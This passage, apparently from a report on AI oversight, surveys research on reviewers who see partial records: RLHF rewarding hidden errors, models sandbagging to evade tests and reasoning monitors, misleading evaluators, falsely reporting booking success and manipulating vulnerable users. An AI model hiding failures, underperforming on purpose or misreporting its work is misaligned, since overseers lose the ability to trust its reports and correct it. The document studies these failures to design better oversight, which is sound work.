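Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, approaches the problem from the reviewer's side. The theory describes any agent, human or machine, by the inputs that it cannot tell apart. Two inputs belong to the same cell if the agent perceives them identically, and the full set of cells is the agent's partition. If $P(s)$ is what a reviewer perceives of case $s$, then every verdict is some function $g(P(s))$, and so

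$$P(s) = P(s') \implies g(P(s)) = g(P(s'))$$

Suppose the system leaves a specialist's letter out of its summary of one claimant's file, and another claimant's file never contained such a letter. If the two summaries are identical, a panel that reads only summaries has to treat the claimants alike, however expert its members are. Training on the panel's verdicts must then reward both summaries equally. In the plagiarism example, reviewers would likewise be unable to tell original work from an equally polished copy.

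Mahran gives a small example in which a judge grades solutions to problems. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. A judge who reads only the final answer can sort the solutions into ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution, and no marking scheme based on the answer alone can separate the two, however detailed it is. A second judge who reads only the reasoning can sort them into just two groups, but together the judges can tell all 20 solutions apart.

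More generally, Mahran proves that an extra reviewer lets a group distinguish more cases only if that reviewer can tell apart two cases that all the others confuse. Ten more doctors reading the same summaries could not do this, but one clerk who checked each file for specialists' letters could. An agency adding a reviewer should therefore consider what that person will see before deciding how senior they need to be.

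Extra doctors can still help. The theory treats perception as exact, but real doctors get tired and overlook things, so a second reader may notice a contradiction that the first one missed. The theory also counts a reviewer as an improvement whether they can tell apart one rare pair of files or thousands of common pairs. Kohli's measurements of correlated errors are a better guide to how much an extra vote helps on ordinary cases.

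A further result seems the most useful for designing a panel. If the system controls one of the reviewers' several sources of information, and they check that all the sources are consistent, it can mislead them only about distinctions that every other source misses. The appeals system controls its summary, but a records office could keep an index of each file, closed to the system, that shows whether a specialist's letter exists. Reading the index might take a minute, and it would contradict a summary stating that no specialist had seen the claimant. The system could still misreport what the letter says, because the index would not show that.

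A longer explanation from the system would not be an independent source, since the system would write that too. The theorem also assumes that reviewers take in and compare every source, so a full file offers much less protection than the theorem suggests if they only skim it.

### Why passing a test sets no upper limit

The partition theory also covers systems that hide what they can do. Mahran proves that if a system can draw every distinction its evaluator draws, it can behave exactly as if it could draw no others. If it misses one of those distinctions, it cannot hide this from an evaluator who tests both of the inputs it confuses. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a system has at least a certain level of discernment, but never that it has no more.

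Failure is therefore an unreliable sign of concealment. In the example with the worked solutions, one system misreads every 8 as a 3, and so fails when the judge reads only final answers. Another system can assess the reasoning but hides this ability, and it passes every test that this judge can set. A detector that equated failure with concealment would flag the honest system and clear the one that was hiding something. Mahran recommends also testing such detectors on honest but weak systems, to find out how often they wrongly flag one.

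The distinction between what a system cannot do and what it leaves out matters less for the benefits panel, because a claimant needs the same correction whether the system could not read their letter or omitted it. The distinction matters much more when outside experts assess whether a model is dangerous. METR's agreement with Anthropic, for example, rested mainly on the limits of what the company's models could do. If the evidence for such limits comes only from how a model behaves in tests, Mahran's result means the conclusion assumes the model was not holding back.

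These theorems show what a system could do, not what real systems tend to do. To imitate a weaker system convincingly, a model would have to know how that system's behaviour looks to an evaluator and be able to reproduce it. Mahran cites 2025 experiments in which Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel instructed models to underperform while a monitor read the models' written reasoning. When the models did not know about the monitor, it approved 2–6% of the attempts that succeeded in lowering the score. When they did know, it approved 16–36%, so it still caught most of them.

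The guarantee that weakness will show is also hard to achieve, because the evaluator must test both members of a confused pair. Mahran does not calculate how many tests that would take. A panel with little time for full files would miss most such pairs.

The results about hidden abilities apply only while the model stays unchanged. When Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' parameters in 2025, the scores of models instructed to underperform rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Mahran explains that noise can break the mechanism of concealment before it breaks the ability itself. A panel that sees only a system's outputs cannot run this test, so it would need the developer to run it or provide access to the parameters.

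## What is rewarded when reviewers see part of the record

A panel that sees only a system's outputs has to guess the rest of the record, and training then rewards whatever leads the panel to guess favourably. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of RLHF under these conditions.

In the model, the system passes through a sequence of states $s$. For an appeal, these might be reading the file, finding a specialist's letter and writing a summary. The sequence has a true value to the reviewer, $G(s)$. The reviewer sees only an observation $o$, here the summary, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid o)$, a probability for each sequence that might lie behind it. The reviewer then rates the average value under that belief:

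$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\,G(s')$$

Suppose the panel reads a summary that mentions no letter and thinks there is a 90% chance that the denial it describes is sound. If a sound denial is worth 1 and a wrong denial is worth −1, the panel rates the summary at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, whether or not the denial is sound.

A policy is a system's rule for choosing actions. Its true performance, $J$, is the average of $G$ over everything it does, and its apparent performance, $J_{\text{obs}}$, is the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. Standard RLHF treats a rating of the record as a rating of what happened, so with unlimited comparisons it selects the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$.

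In the model, reviewers choose between records according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using the values they believe the records have. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic because they expect real reviewers to cause problems at least as bad as those in the model.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The panel's rating of 0.8 overestimates the wrong denial by 1.8 and underestimates the sound one by 0.2. In general, the overestimation error $E^+$ and the underestimation error $E^-$ of a sequence are

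$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

Lang and colleagues average these errors over a policy's behaviour and compare the policy with the truly best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent performance are both higher than the best policy's. The term, like "incentive", does not imply intent. A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy but worse true performance. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was thorough, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

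Their central theorem is that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best and rates the best one lower, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation, and that the reviewer's belief about a record does not depend on which policy produced it.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals $J_{\text{obs}} - J$, the gap between how well the policy appears to perform and how well it does perform. This gap is larger for the selected policy than for the best one, because the selected policy looks better and performs worse. The selected policy must therefore produce more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation together with a better appearance is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation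 together with worse performance is overjustification.

The theorem does not imply that every misleading policy is bad. Lang and colleagues also construct cases in which RLHF picks the best action even though reviewers overestimate its value, and others in which RLHF picks a poor action whose value reviewers underestimate.

### When hiding an error pays

In the main example, an AI assistant installs software while a reviewer reads the log. The assistant first installs drivers for a graphics chip, which is worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the chip for general computing. Success is worth 10 and failure −5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, so a failed attempt leaves no trace in the log. The reviewer dislikes this, so a hidden failure is worth $-5 - r$, where $r$ is the extra penalty.

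If the log shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA, the assistant either never tried or hid a failure. The reviewer's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure. With a 50% chance that the installation works and an $r$ of 1, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these values:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
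| Install drivers and stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, RLHF selects the policy that suppresses errors, and at 90% it selects the honest one. A visible failure costs the assistant 5, while a silent log costs it the reviewer's suspicion times $5 + r$. Suppressing errors therefore pays whenever

$$\text{suspicion} < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

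The threshold is about 83% when $r$ is 1. If the reviewer minded hidden failures much more and $r$ were 5, it would fall to 50%. A reviewer who strongly objects to concealment will still reward it if they rarely suspect it.

Suspicion can also lower performance. If the installation has only a 10% chance of working, the assistant should install the drivers and stop. But at 90% suspicion, stopping still looks like a hidden failure and scores −4.4, while a logged attempt scores −2.5. RLHF therefore selects the attempt, and true performance falls from 1 to −2.5. This is overjustification, in which the assistant makes a nearly hopeless attempt because reviewers can then see from the log that it hid nothing.

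Lower suspicion would not help either. Trying to install CUDA with errors suppressed leaves the same silent log as stopping, unless the installation works and earns a high rating. Trying this way therefore looks better than stopping whenever it has any chance of success. Stopping is actually best when that chance is below one in three, but RLHF does not select it at any level of suspicion.

In a companion example, the assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The default log reports only errors, so it looks the same whether NumPy was installed successfully or skipped. The assistant can also produce a long log that proves success, which the reviewer would rather not read. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the long log, a reviewer who is more than 30% confident that silence means success rewards the assistant for skipping NumPy. A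 less confident reviewer rewards the long log. The best policy, a normal installation with the default log, never gets the highest reward.

### A calibrated panel can still reward omission

The benefits panel might try to avoid this problem by holding accurate beliefs. Suppose 10% of the files behind the system's denials contain a contrary letter from a specialist. A denial is worth 1 if the file has no such letter. If the summary mentions a letter, the denial is worth 0, because the panel can overturn it. If the summary leaves the letter out, the denial is worth −1. The panel believes that 10% of summaries that mention no letter hide one, so it rates all the denials with such summaries at 0.8.

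| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Mention every letter | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Leave every letter out | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Training selects a system that leaves every letter out. The panel's belief is exactly right for that system, and its ratings are right on average because it overestimates wrong denials and underestimates sound ones by amounts that cancel out. A check of average ratings would therefore not reveal a problem. The omission still counts as deceptive inflation, because a system that mentioned every letter would cause no overestimation.

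The panel would stop rewarding omission only if it believed that more than half of these summaries hid a letter, but at most 10% do. If it suspected 60% of them, it would rate a sound denial with nothing to disclose at −0.2, lower than a wrong denial with its letter disclosed. The system could then gain by sending healthy claimants for unnecessary medical examinations so that it had something to disclose.

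Lang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the reviewer knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. The panel would then rate a silent summary from a fully disclosing system at 1, and disclosure would score higher, 0.90 to 0.80. They call this case unrealistic. A doctor comparing two summaries cannot tell which policy wrote each one.

Sometimes no way of rating the record makes the best action score highest. In another of their examples, the best action usually leads to a good outcome but occasionally to a visibly different one, while a worse action always leaves the same record as the good outcome. In a benefits case, the system could obtain a missing hospital record, which usually produces a tidy file but sometimes a visible delay, or it could guess and always produce a tidy file. If the panel prefers tidy files, guessing scores higher because it never causes a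 delay. If the panel prefers files that show a delay, the system scores highest by causing delays.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the trade-off as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the reviewer's error in its favour grows by at least as much as true performance falls. In the installation example at 50% suspicion, suppressing errors lowers true value by 0.5 and raises the reviewer's error in the policy's favour by 1.5.

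They then add a monitor that reads the full record, and a verifier that checks the cases the monitor flags and penalises the system for those it confirms. With a perfect verifier, deception is no longer rewarded if the average penalty exceeds the increase in error. In the example, suppressing errors produces a hidden failure half the time, so a penalty above 3 for each confirmed failure would be enough. A fallible verifier can also work if its scores always stay close enough to the correct ones and the penalty remains large enough.

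In tests with small language models, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26% on a measure of reduced deception in a role-playing task. To use this method, the benefits agency would have a monitor read every file in full.

Even a complete file would not show the panel everything that matters. *RLHS* (2025) points out that Lang and colleagues' model leaves out what happens to people after the interaction ends. If a claimant's health collapses six months after a denial, no record the panel could have read at the time would show it.

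### What no number of ratings can reveal

If the agency cannot show reviewers more, it could at least account in training for what they saw and probably believed. Lang and colleagues tested this idea on their two software examples with a simulated reviewer whose beliefs they knew exactly. The learning algorithm used those beliefs to infer what the reviewer valued, then selected the best policy for those values.

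| Example | Chance of success | Reviewer's reading of a silent log | Standard RLHF selects | RLHF that models the reviewer's view selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Suppress errors | Suppress errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Try and log errors | Stop (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Skip NumPy | Install normally (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Produce the long log | Install normally (best) |

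Modelling the reviewer's view produced the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues' theory did not guarantee the success in the CUDA case with a 10% chance, so they attribute it to luck.

The theory in question is their ambiguity theorem. Even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the reviewer's beliefs, a learner can narrow the reviewer's values down only to

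$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c$$

Here $c$ is a constant, which does not affect the choice of policy. $G'$ is any change in values that averages to zero under the reviewer's belief for every possible record, so that no rating changes, and that can be produced by assigning a fixed reward to each state. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity, written $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$ in the paper's notation. If it contains only zero, the learner can get everything it needs from the ratings.

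In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the reviewer thinks the two cases equally likely, the ratings depend only on their average value, which is 10. A learner could correctly infer that success is worth 10 in both cases. It could also infer that success is worth 110 with errors suppressed and −90 with normal logging. Both sets of values fit every rating, but a system trained on the second would suppress errors.

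The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, even though stopping and a quiet success leave the same log. The reviewer's ratings of other logs reveal the value of every step involved in stopping. The learner can use these values, together with the rating of the shared log, to work out the value of a quiet success.

The benefits panel is closer to the CUDA case. When a summary of a denial mentions no letter, either no letter exists or the system omitted it, and ratings of such summaries show only the average value of denials across the two cases. A few ratings of full files could distinguish the cases, as could a written rule that omission is unacceptable. The theorem doesn't rule out either remedy, because it covers only what a learner can infer from comparisons of records.

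Modelling the reviewer can also backfire. Lang and colleagues give a case in which some values that fit all the ratings lead to worse policies than standard RLHF would choose. But they prove that when the ratings leave no ambiguity about the values, small errors in the assumptions about the reviewer's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

Nobody can write down what a doctor believes about every possible history of a file, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling beliefs about a smaller set of features. A panel of doctors might judge a summary by how complete and how clearly written it seems. If they always believed that a summary was as complete as it was clear, their ratings would reveal only the combined value of the two features. If they also rated some clear summaries that they knew to be incomplete,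 the learner could separate the two values.

More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the reviewer's beliefs across all observations cover every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré also show that an approximate model can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such models from large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

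### When the system decides whether to ask

Deceptive inflation and overjustification occur when a system pursues apparent performance instead of true performance. Training on partial records can produce such a system even if it had no bad goals beforehand. The ambiguity theorem is about what can be learned from ratings, and it holds whatever the system's goals are. In the games described below, the system and the person have exactly the same goals, so there is no misalignment.

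In the original off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), an AI system can act, switch itself off or wait for a person's decision. If the person is rational and has all the information the system has, the system loses nothing by waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) lets each side have information that the other lacks.

In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running. The assistant knows only whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

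| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for the person's decision, the person does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code at once and asks only about new code. A person who knows this policy can infer from being asked that the code is new.

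Garber and colleagues show that a system can consult a person less often when that person is better informed. In a variant with three equally likely versions, the assistant's code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version, the assistant should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. If the person sees the full version number, the assistant should ask only about type B and run type A without permission, which raises the average to 4/3. The person can then tell when type B is safe, but only if the assistant never asks about type A.

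Better information never reduces the payoff that an ideally coordinated pair can achieve, but it can make the outcome worse if the person infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask. Better information and communication can each make consultation more or less frequent. In some constructed examples, letting the assistant send one extra message takes it from always asking to almost never asking. If the assistant can communicate everything it has seen, the person can make every decision without any loss.

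A benefits agency that judged oversight by the number of appeals referred to caseworkers could misread a fall in referrals. After caseworkers get better records, referrals might fall because the system is using their knowledge more efficiently, or because it has learned to avoid scrutiny.

Garber and colleagues do not conclude that fewer referrals are always acceptable. The payoffs in their model may leave out part of what people value, including control itself. The model also assumes that asking does not reduce the payoffs and that the game lasts one round.

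Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds a penalty for asking. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot can detect whether the shelf is about to collapse but does not know how the operator weighs safety against speed. The operator knows her own priorities but cannot inspect the shelf.

For an operator who cares about safety, the action is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, so the action seems worth doing:

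$$0.70 \times 430 - 0.30 \times 840 = 49$$

If she treats a request for permission as routine, she will approve it. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so a robot that shares her goals does not ask. It takes the item even when it knows that the shelf will probably collapse.

If both sides understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is faulty, she will stop it whenever it asks. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the kind of operator who would want to stop, so the average gain over never asking is

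$$0.30 \times (0.50 \times 840 - 100) = 96$$

With a shared signal, asking is worthwhile whenever the robot puts the chance of a fault above about 12%, however unlikely the operator thought a fault was. Without a shared signal, the operator will step in only if she also puts that chance above about 34%. Tong calls the region between the two rules a slab of avoidable harm.

Over repeated rounds, the operator may learn from accidents that the robot's proposals are dangerous. The robot can also make a first request that she will ignore, so that she takes later ones seriously. Tong shows that this can be better than never asking, but does not establish how best to combine it with learning from accidents.

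The benefits agency could apply the idea by reserving one flag for denials with strong contrary evidence. If the system attached the flag to every difficult file, caseworkers would soon treat it as routine. The flag also depends on the shared goals in Tong's model. A system rewarded for approved denials would have a reason to leave it off.

### Interference by a helpful assistant

Even an assistant that shares a person's goals may have reason to hide information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines interference as an action that gives the person less information than another action with otherwise identical effects. The paper avoids the word "deception" because interference leaves a person who knows the assistant's policy more uncertain but not misled.

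Their version of the CUDA example shows how much the assistant's goal matters. The assistant tries an installation that works half the time, with logging off by default. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it did not. Without a log, the person should not run it, and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a success, for an average of 0.5. An assistant whose goal is a good result from the experiment therefore switches logging on and reveals its failures, whereas Lang and colleagues' assistant earned a higher rating by hiding its failures.

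Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why a helpful assistant might interfere, one of which is to convey what it knows. Suppose a person asks for a list of available software versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the rest of the system. If it cannot send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list.

An assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. For example, if someone sees two similar computers as different types, choosing between them reveals a preference that the assistant can use later. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant does not need to interfere for either reason if both sides can communicate freely, though they note that real messages take time and people may misunderstand them.

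The remaining reason applies even when neither side has private information. People make mistakes, and more detail can lead to more of them. In one example, a person must choose between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A full manual gives the exact values. A short summary shows only which setting is better, so the person expects that setting to be worth 4 on average. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose wrongly more often when the difference between the options is small. Under this assumption, the average result in the example is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

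One reason to give the panel summaries is that a doctor may decide better without the duplicate forms and old invoices. But a summary that leaves out pages to help the doctor can look the same as one that leaves out a letter to win approval.

The software list remains informative as long as the person knows the rule for removing versions. The agency could likewise set a rule for summaries, for example that the system may drop duplicates and invoices but must mention every specialist's letter. If the system followed the rule, doctors could infer from a summary that mentioned no letter that the file had none. The panel would still have to read some full files to check whether the system followed the rule.

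## Experiments on training for evaluators' approval

Lang and colleagues' theorem describes the policy that RLHF would select with unlimited comparisons. Real training stops much sooner, and it usually starts from a model that mostly tells the truth, so it might never reach a misleading policy. Several groups have tested whether it does by training small language models on evaluators' approval, then measuring approval and correctness separately.

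### More approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two tasks with known answers. In one, Llama-2-7B read a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

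For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one on the general preferences of chatbot users. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The people who then judged the outputs were fairly skilled. The 35 who checked answers were experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they had three minutes per answer with the story in front of them. Ten students with Python experience checked the programs, with ten minutes for each and the ability to run it. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

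| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong outputs became more convincing. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had guessed between the two answers.

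Carelessness does not seem to explain this, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. Reinforcement learning in itself does not seem to explain it either. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, correctness rose, and evaluators accepted wrong outputs much less often than after training on the imperfect signals.

### The failed replication

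Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They estimated, using GPT-4o, that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not see the story at all, so it could not recognise the right answer either. Under these conditions, training could teach the model little except how to make its answers sound right.

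They then reran the version that used general chatbot preferences. With the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. When they used a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason in writing before answering, and gave both the model and the judge the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

A further run kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the judge. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The model therefore failed to learn the task because of the missing text, but the original drop in accuracy also depended on the older model or how it was prompted.

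The replication also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They found milder cuts in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were incomplete, but did not retrain those models. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary RLHF.

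A second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They also say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real reviewers have no time to check long documents. The second point has some force, since at an ordinary reading speed the evaluators could have read only about a fifth of a story in three minutes. But the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention either restriction.

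The dispute matters less for the benefits panel than for RLHF in general, because the panel reads only summaries. A judge that never sees the story is a fairly good model of such a panel, though a poor one of careful training. The match is imperfect because the appeals system reads the whole file. In the original experiment neither side had the full text, and in the corrected one both did, so neither run tested a system that knows the answer with a reviewer who does not.

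### When only the system knows

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) cover that case with a shopping experiment in *Machine Bullshit*. They trained an assistant, Llama-3-8B, to get high ratings from simulated customers at the end of the conversation. The assistant had access to a product's features, while the customer saw only the price. The researchers varied the information it had about the feature the customer had asked for.

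| What the assistant knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The feature is unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the information was missing, the share of answers that mentioned this fell from 62% to under 10%. A similar drop on the benefits panel would mean that most summaries that should include "the file does not settle this" would leave it out.

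Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions to estimate what it believed about the product. Its beliefs changed much less than its claims did, so they conclude that it still knew the truth but had become less committed to reporting it. This method measures belief indirectly, but if they are right, teaching such a system to read files more carefully would not make its summaries more honest.

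*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a similar result with simulated users who gave a thumbs up or down. In one setting, an assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, and within a few rounds of training the assistant had largely stopped mentioning them and often reported success. This resembles the hidden installation failures that Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

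The researchers then ran therapy-like conversations in which only some users were easy to win over with harmful replies. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

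One remedy, using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, partly backfired. In the booking task, it stopped the false reports of success, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as a problem. A benefits agency that filtered its training data for false statements would have a similar weakness, because a summary can omit a letter and still contain no false statements.

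Outside experts should be harder to exploit than users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its work, so it can learn only what succeeds with annotators on average. An agency could accidentally weaken this protection by sending every psychiatric claim to the same psychiatrist, because the system could then infer from the type of file whose preferences to satisfy.

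These models are all small and old by 2026 standards, and the shopping and booking experiments used simulated ratings for training. The evidence from conversations with people is less dramatic. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that using a reward model to make chatbots more persuasive increased their effect on political views by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. That training rewarded persuasion directly, so training for a panel's approval might have a weaker effect. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders won people over 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human persuaders, but the study didn't test whether training on approval made the AI systems so persuasive.

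### Flawed reviewers in a game of Codenames

With human evaluators, it is hard to tell which weakness a model has exploited. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes an experiment that avoids this problem by simulating the evaluators in a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it guesses a bad one. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses.

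The overseer that rewards each clue is also a short program, so the researchers could specify its flaws exactly. A lazy overseer skips two of the good words and tends to underrate clues. A negligent one skips two of the bad words and tends to overrate clues. A biased one evaluates every word but treats two of the bad words as half as similar to the clue as they are.

The experiment compares three protocols. In the basic one, the model gives only a clue, which the overseer scores. In "consultancy", the model also lists the good words it is aiming for, and the overseer judges whether the guesser will pick them all. In "critiques", a second model names bad words that might be guessed first, and the overseer only has to decide whether any of these objections is valid.

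To see how easily each arrangement could fail, the researchers sometimes gave the model extra reward for deceiving the overseer. This bonus grew with the gap between the flawed overseer's reward and the reward a flawless one would have given. The table shows the trained models' true scores with no bonus and with a bonus of strength 0.75.

| Protocol | Overseer's flaw | True score, no bonus | True score, bonus of 0.75 |
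|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Basic | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Basic | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| Critiques | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Even with no bonus, the negligent overseer in the basic protocol believed the score was 4.22 when it was 2.78. Ordinary training was enough to lead the model to produce clues with problems that this overseer did not check for.

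The protocols differed in how flawed the overseer had to be, and how large the bonus, to visibly lower the true score. In the basic protocol, with an overseer that missed one bad word in four, a bonus of 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 but the overseer's own score by only about 0.05. Under consultancy, a flaw this mild had no visible effect. A visible effect required the fully negligent overseer and a bonus of 0.75, and even then the true score fell by only about 0.3. Critiques made the negligent overseer as good as a careful one, because it no longer had to search for bad words itself. They also reduced the careful overseer's work from about nine comparisons per clue in the basic protocol to about two.

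No protocol corrected the overseer's bias. A critic can point to a bad word, but an overseer who gives that word too little weight will dismiss the objection. In the benefits case, a second AI system could tell a doctor about the specialist's letter on page 412, but it could not do much to correct a doctor who underweights reports of pain.

A game like this can show which flaws a protocol covers, and why. It does not measure how often doctors skip pages or how biased they are, and each figure in the table comes from a single training run. The rules also favour the critiques. One commenter noted that the best objection in this game is always the bad word that actually limits the score, so a critic gains nothing by raising a persuasive but mistaken one. Human reviewers, however, can be talked out of a correct verdict.

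### Does expertise help?

None of these training experiments compared experts with lay evaluators, a limitation Wen and colleagues acknowledge in their own study. Their programming evaluators had relevant training, more time and the ability to run the code, and they accepted fewer wrong outputs than the readers, both before and after the model's training. But the share of wrong outputs they accepted still rose by 18 percentage points, compared with about 24 for the readers. Because the two tasks differ in many ways, this only weakly suggests that expertise reduces the problem without removing it.

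The mammography experiment compared levels of experience directly, though it did not involve training on approval. Experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced were often misled.

The evidence that time and access matter is somewhat stronger. Groups of three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers to the story questions. Individual readers with three minutes disagreed with those answers more than 40% of the time, even before the model's training. The replication that gave both the model and the judge access to the full story reached 72% accuracy, while the one that didn't stayed near chance.

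The Codenames results suggest that experts' time is best spent weighing evidence, such as deciding how much a specialist's letter should count, because none of the protocols could make up for an overseer who judged badly. Searching a 600-page file for contrary evidence takes patience, and an agency can give much of that work to a clerk or another AI system instead of its doctors.

### The errors that survive review

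Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026) that training on human approval concentrates a system's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Their paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but the argument should hold for any task that lacks clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

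Suppose the appeals system makes 100 wrong denials, of which 80 are obvious and 20 are subtle. If the panel reviewed them all, it would catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, for a total of 66 caught and 34 missed. Suppose training on the panel's verdicts then eliminates 70 of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones, because the system is rarely penalised for those.

| | Wrong denials | Caught | Missed | Share of missed errors that are subtle |
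|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 66 | 34 | 53% |
| After training | 30 | 10 | 20 | 90% |

The system has improved, but while the panel sees its catches fall by 85%, the errors it misses fall by only 41%. If training had instead eliminated only 50 of the obvious errors and made another 20 subtle, the panel would catch 12 errors and miss 38, which is more than it missed before training. Its records would still look nearly as good.

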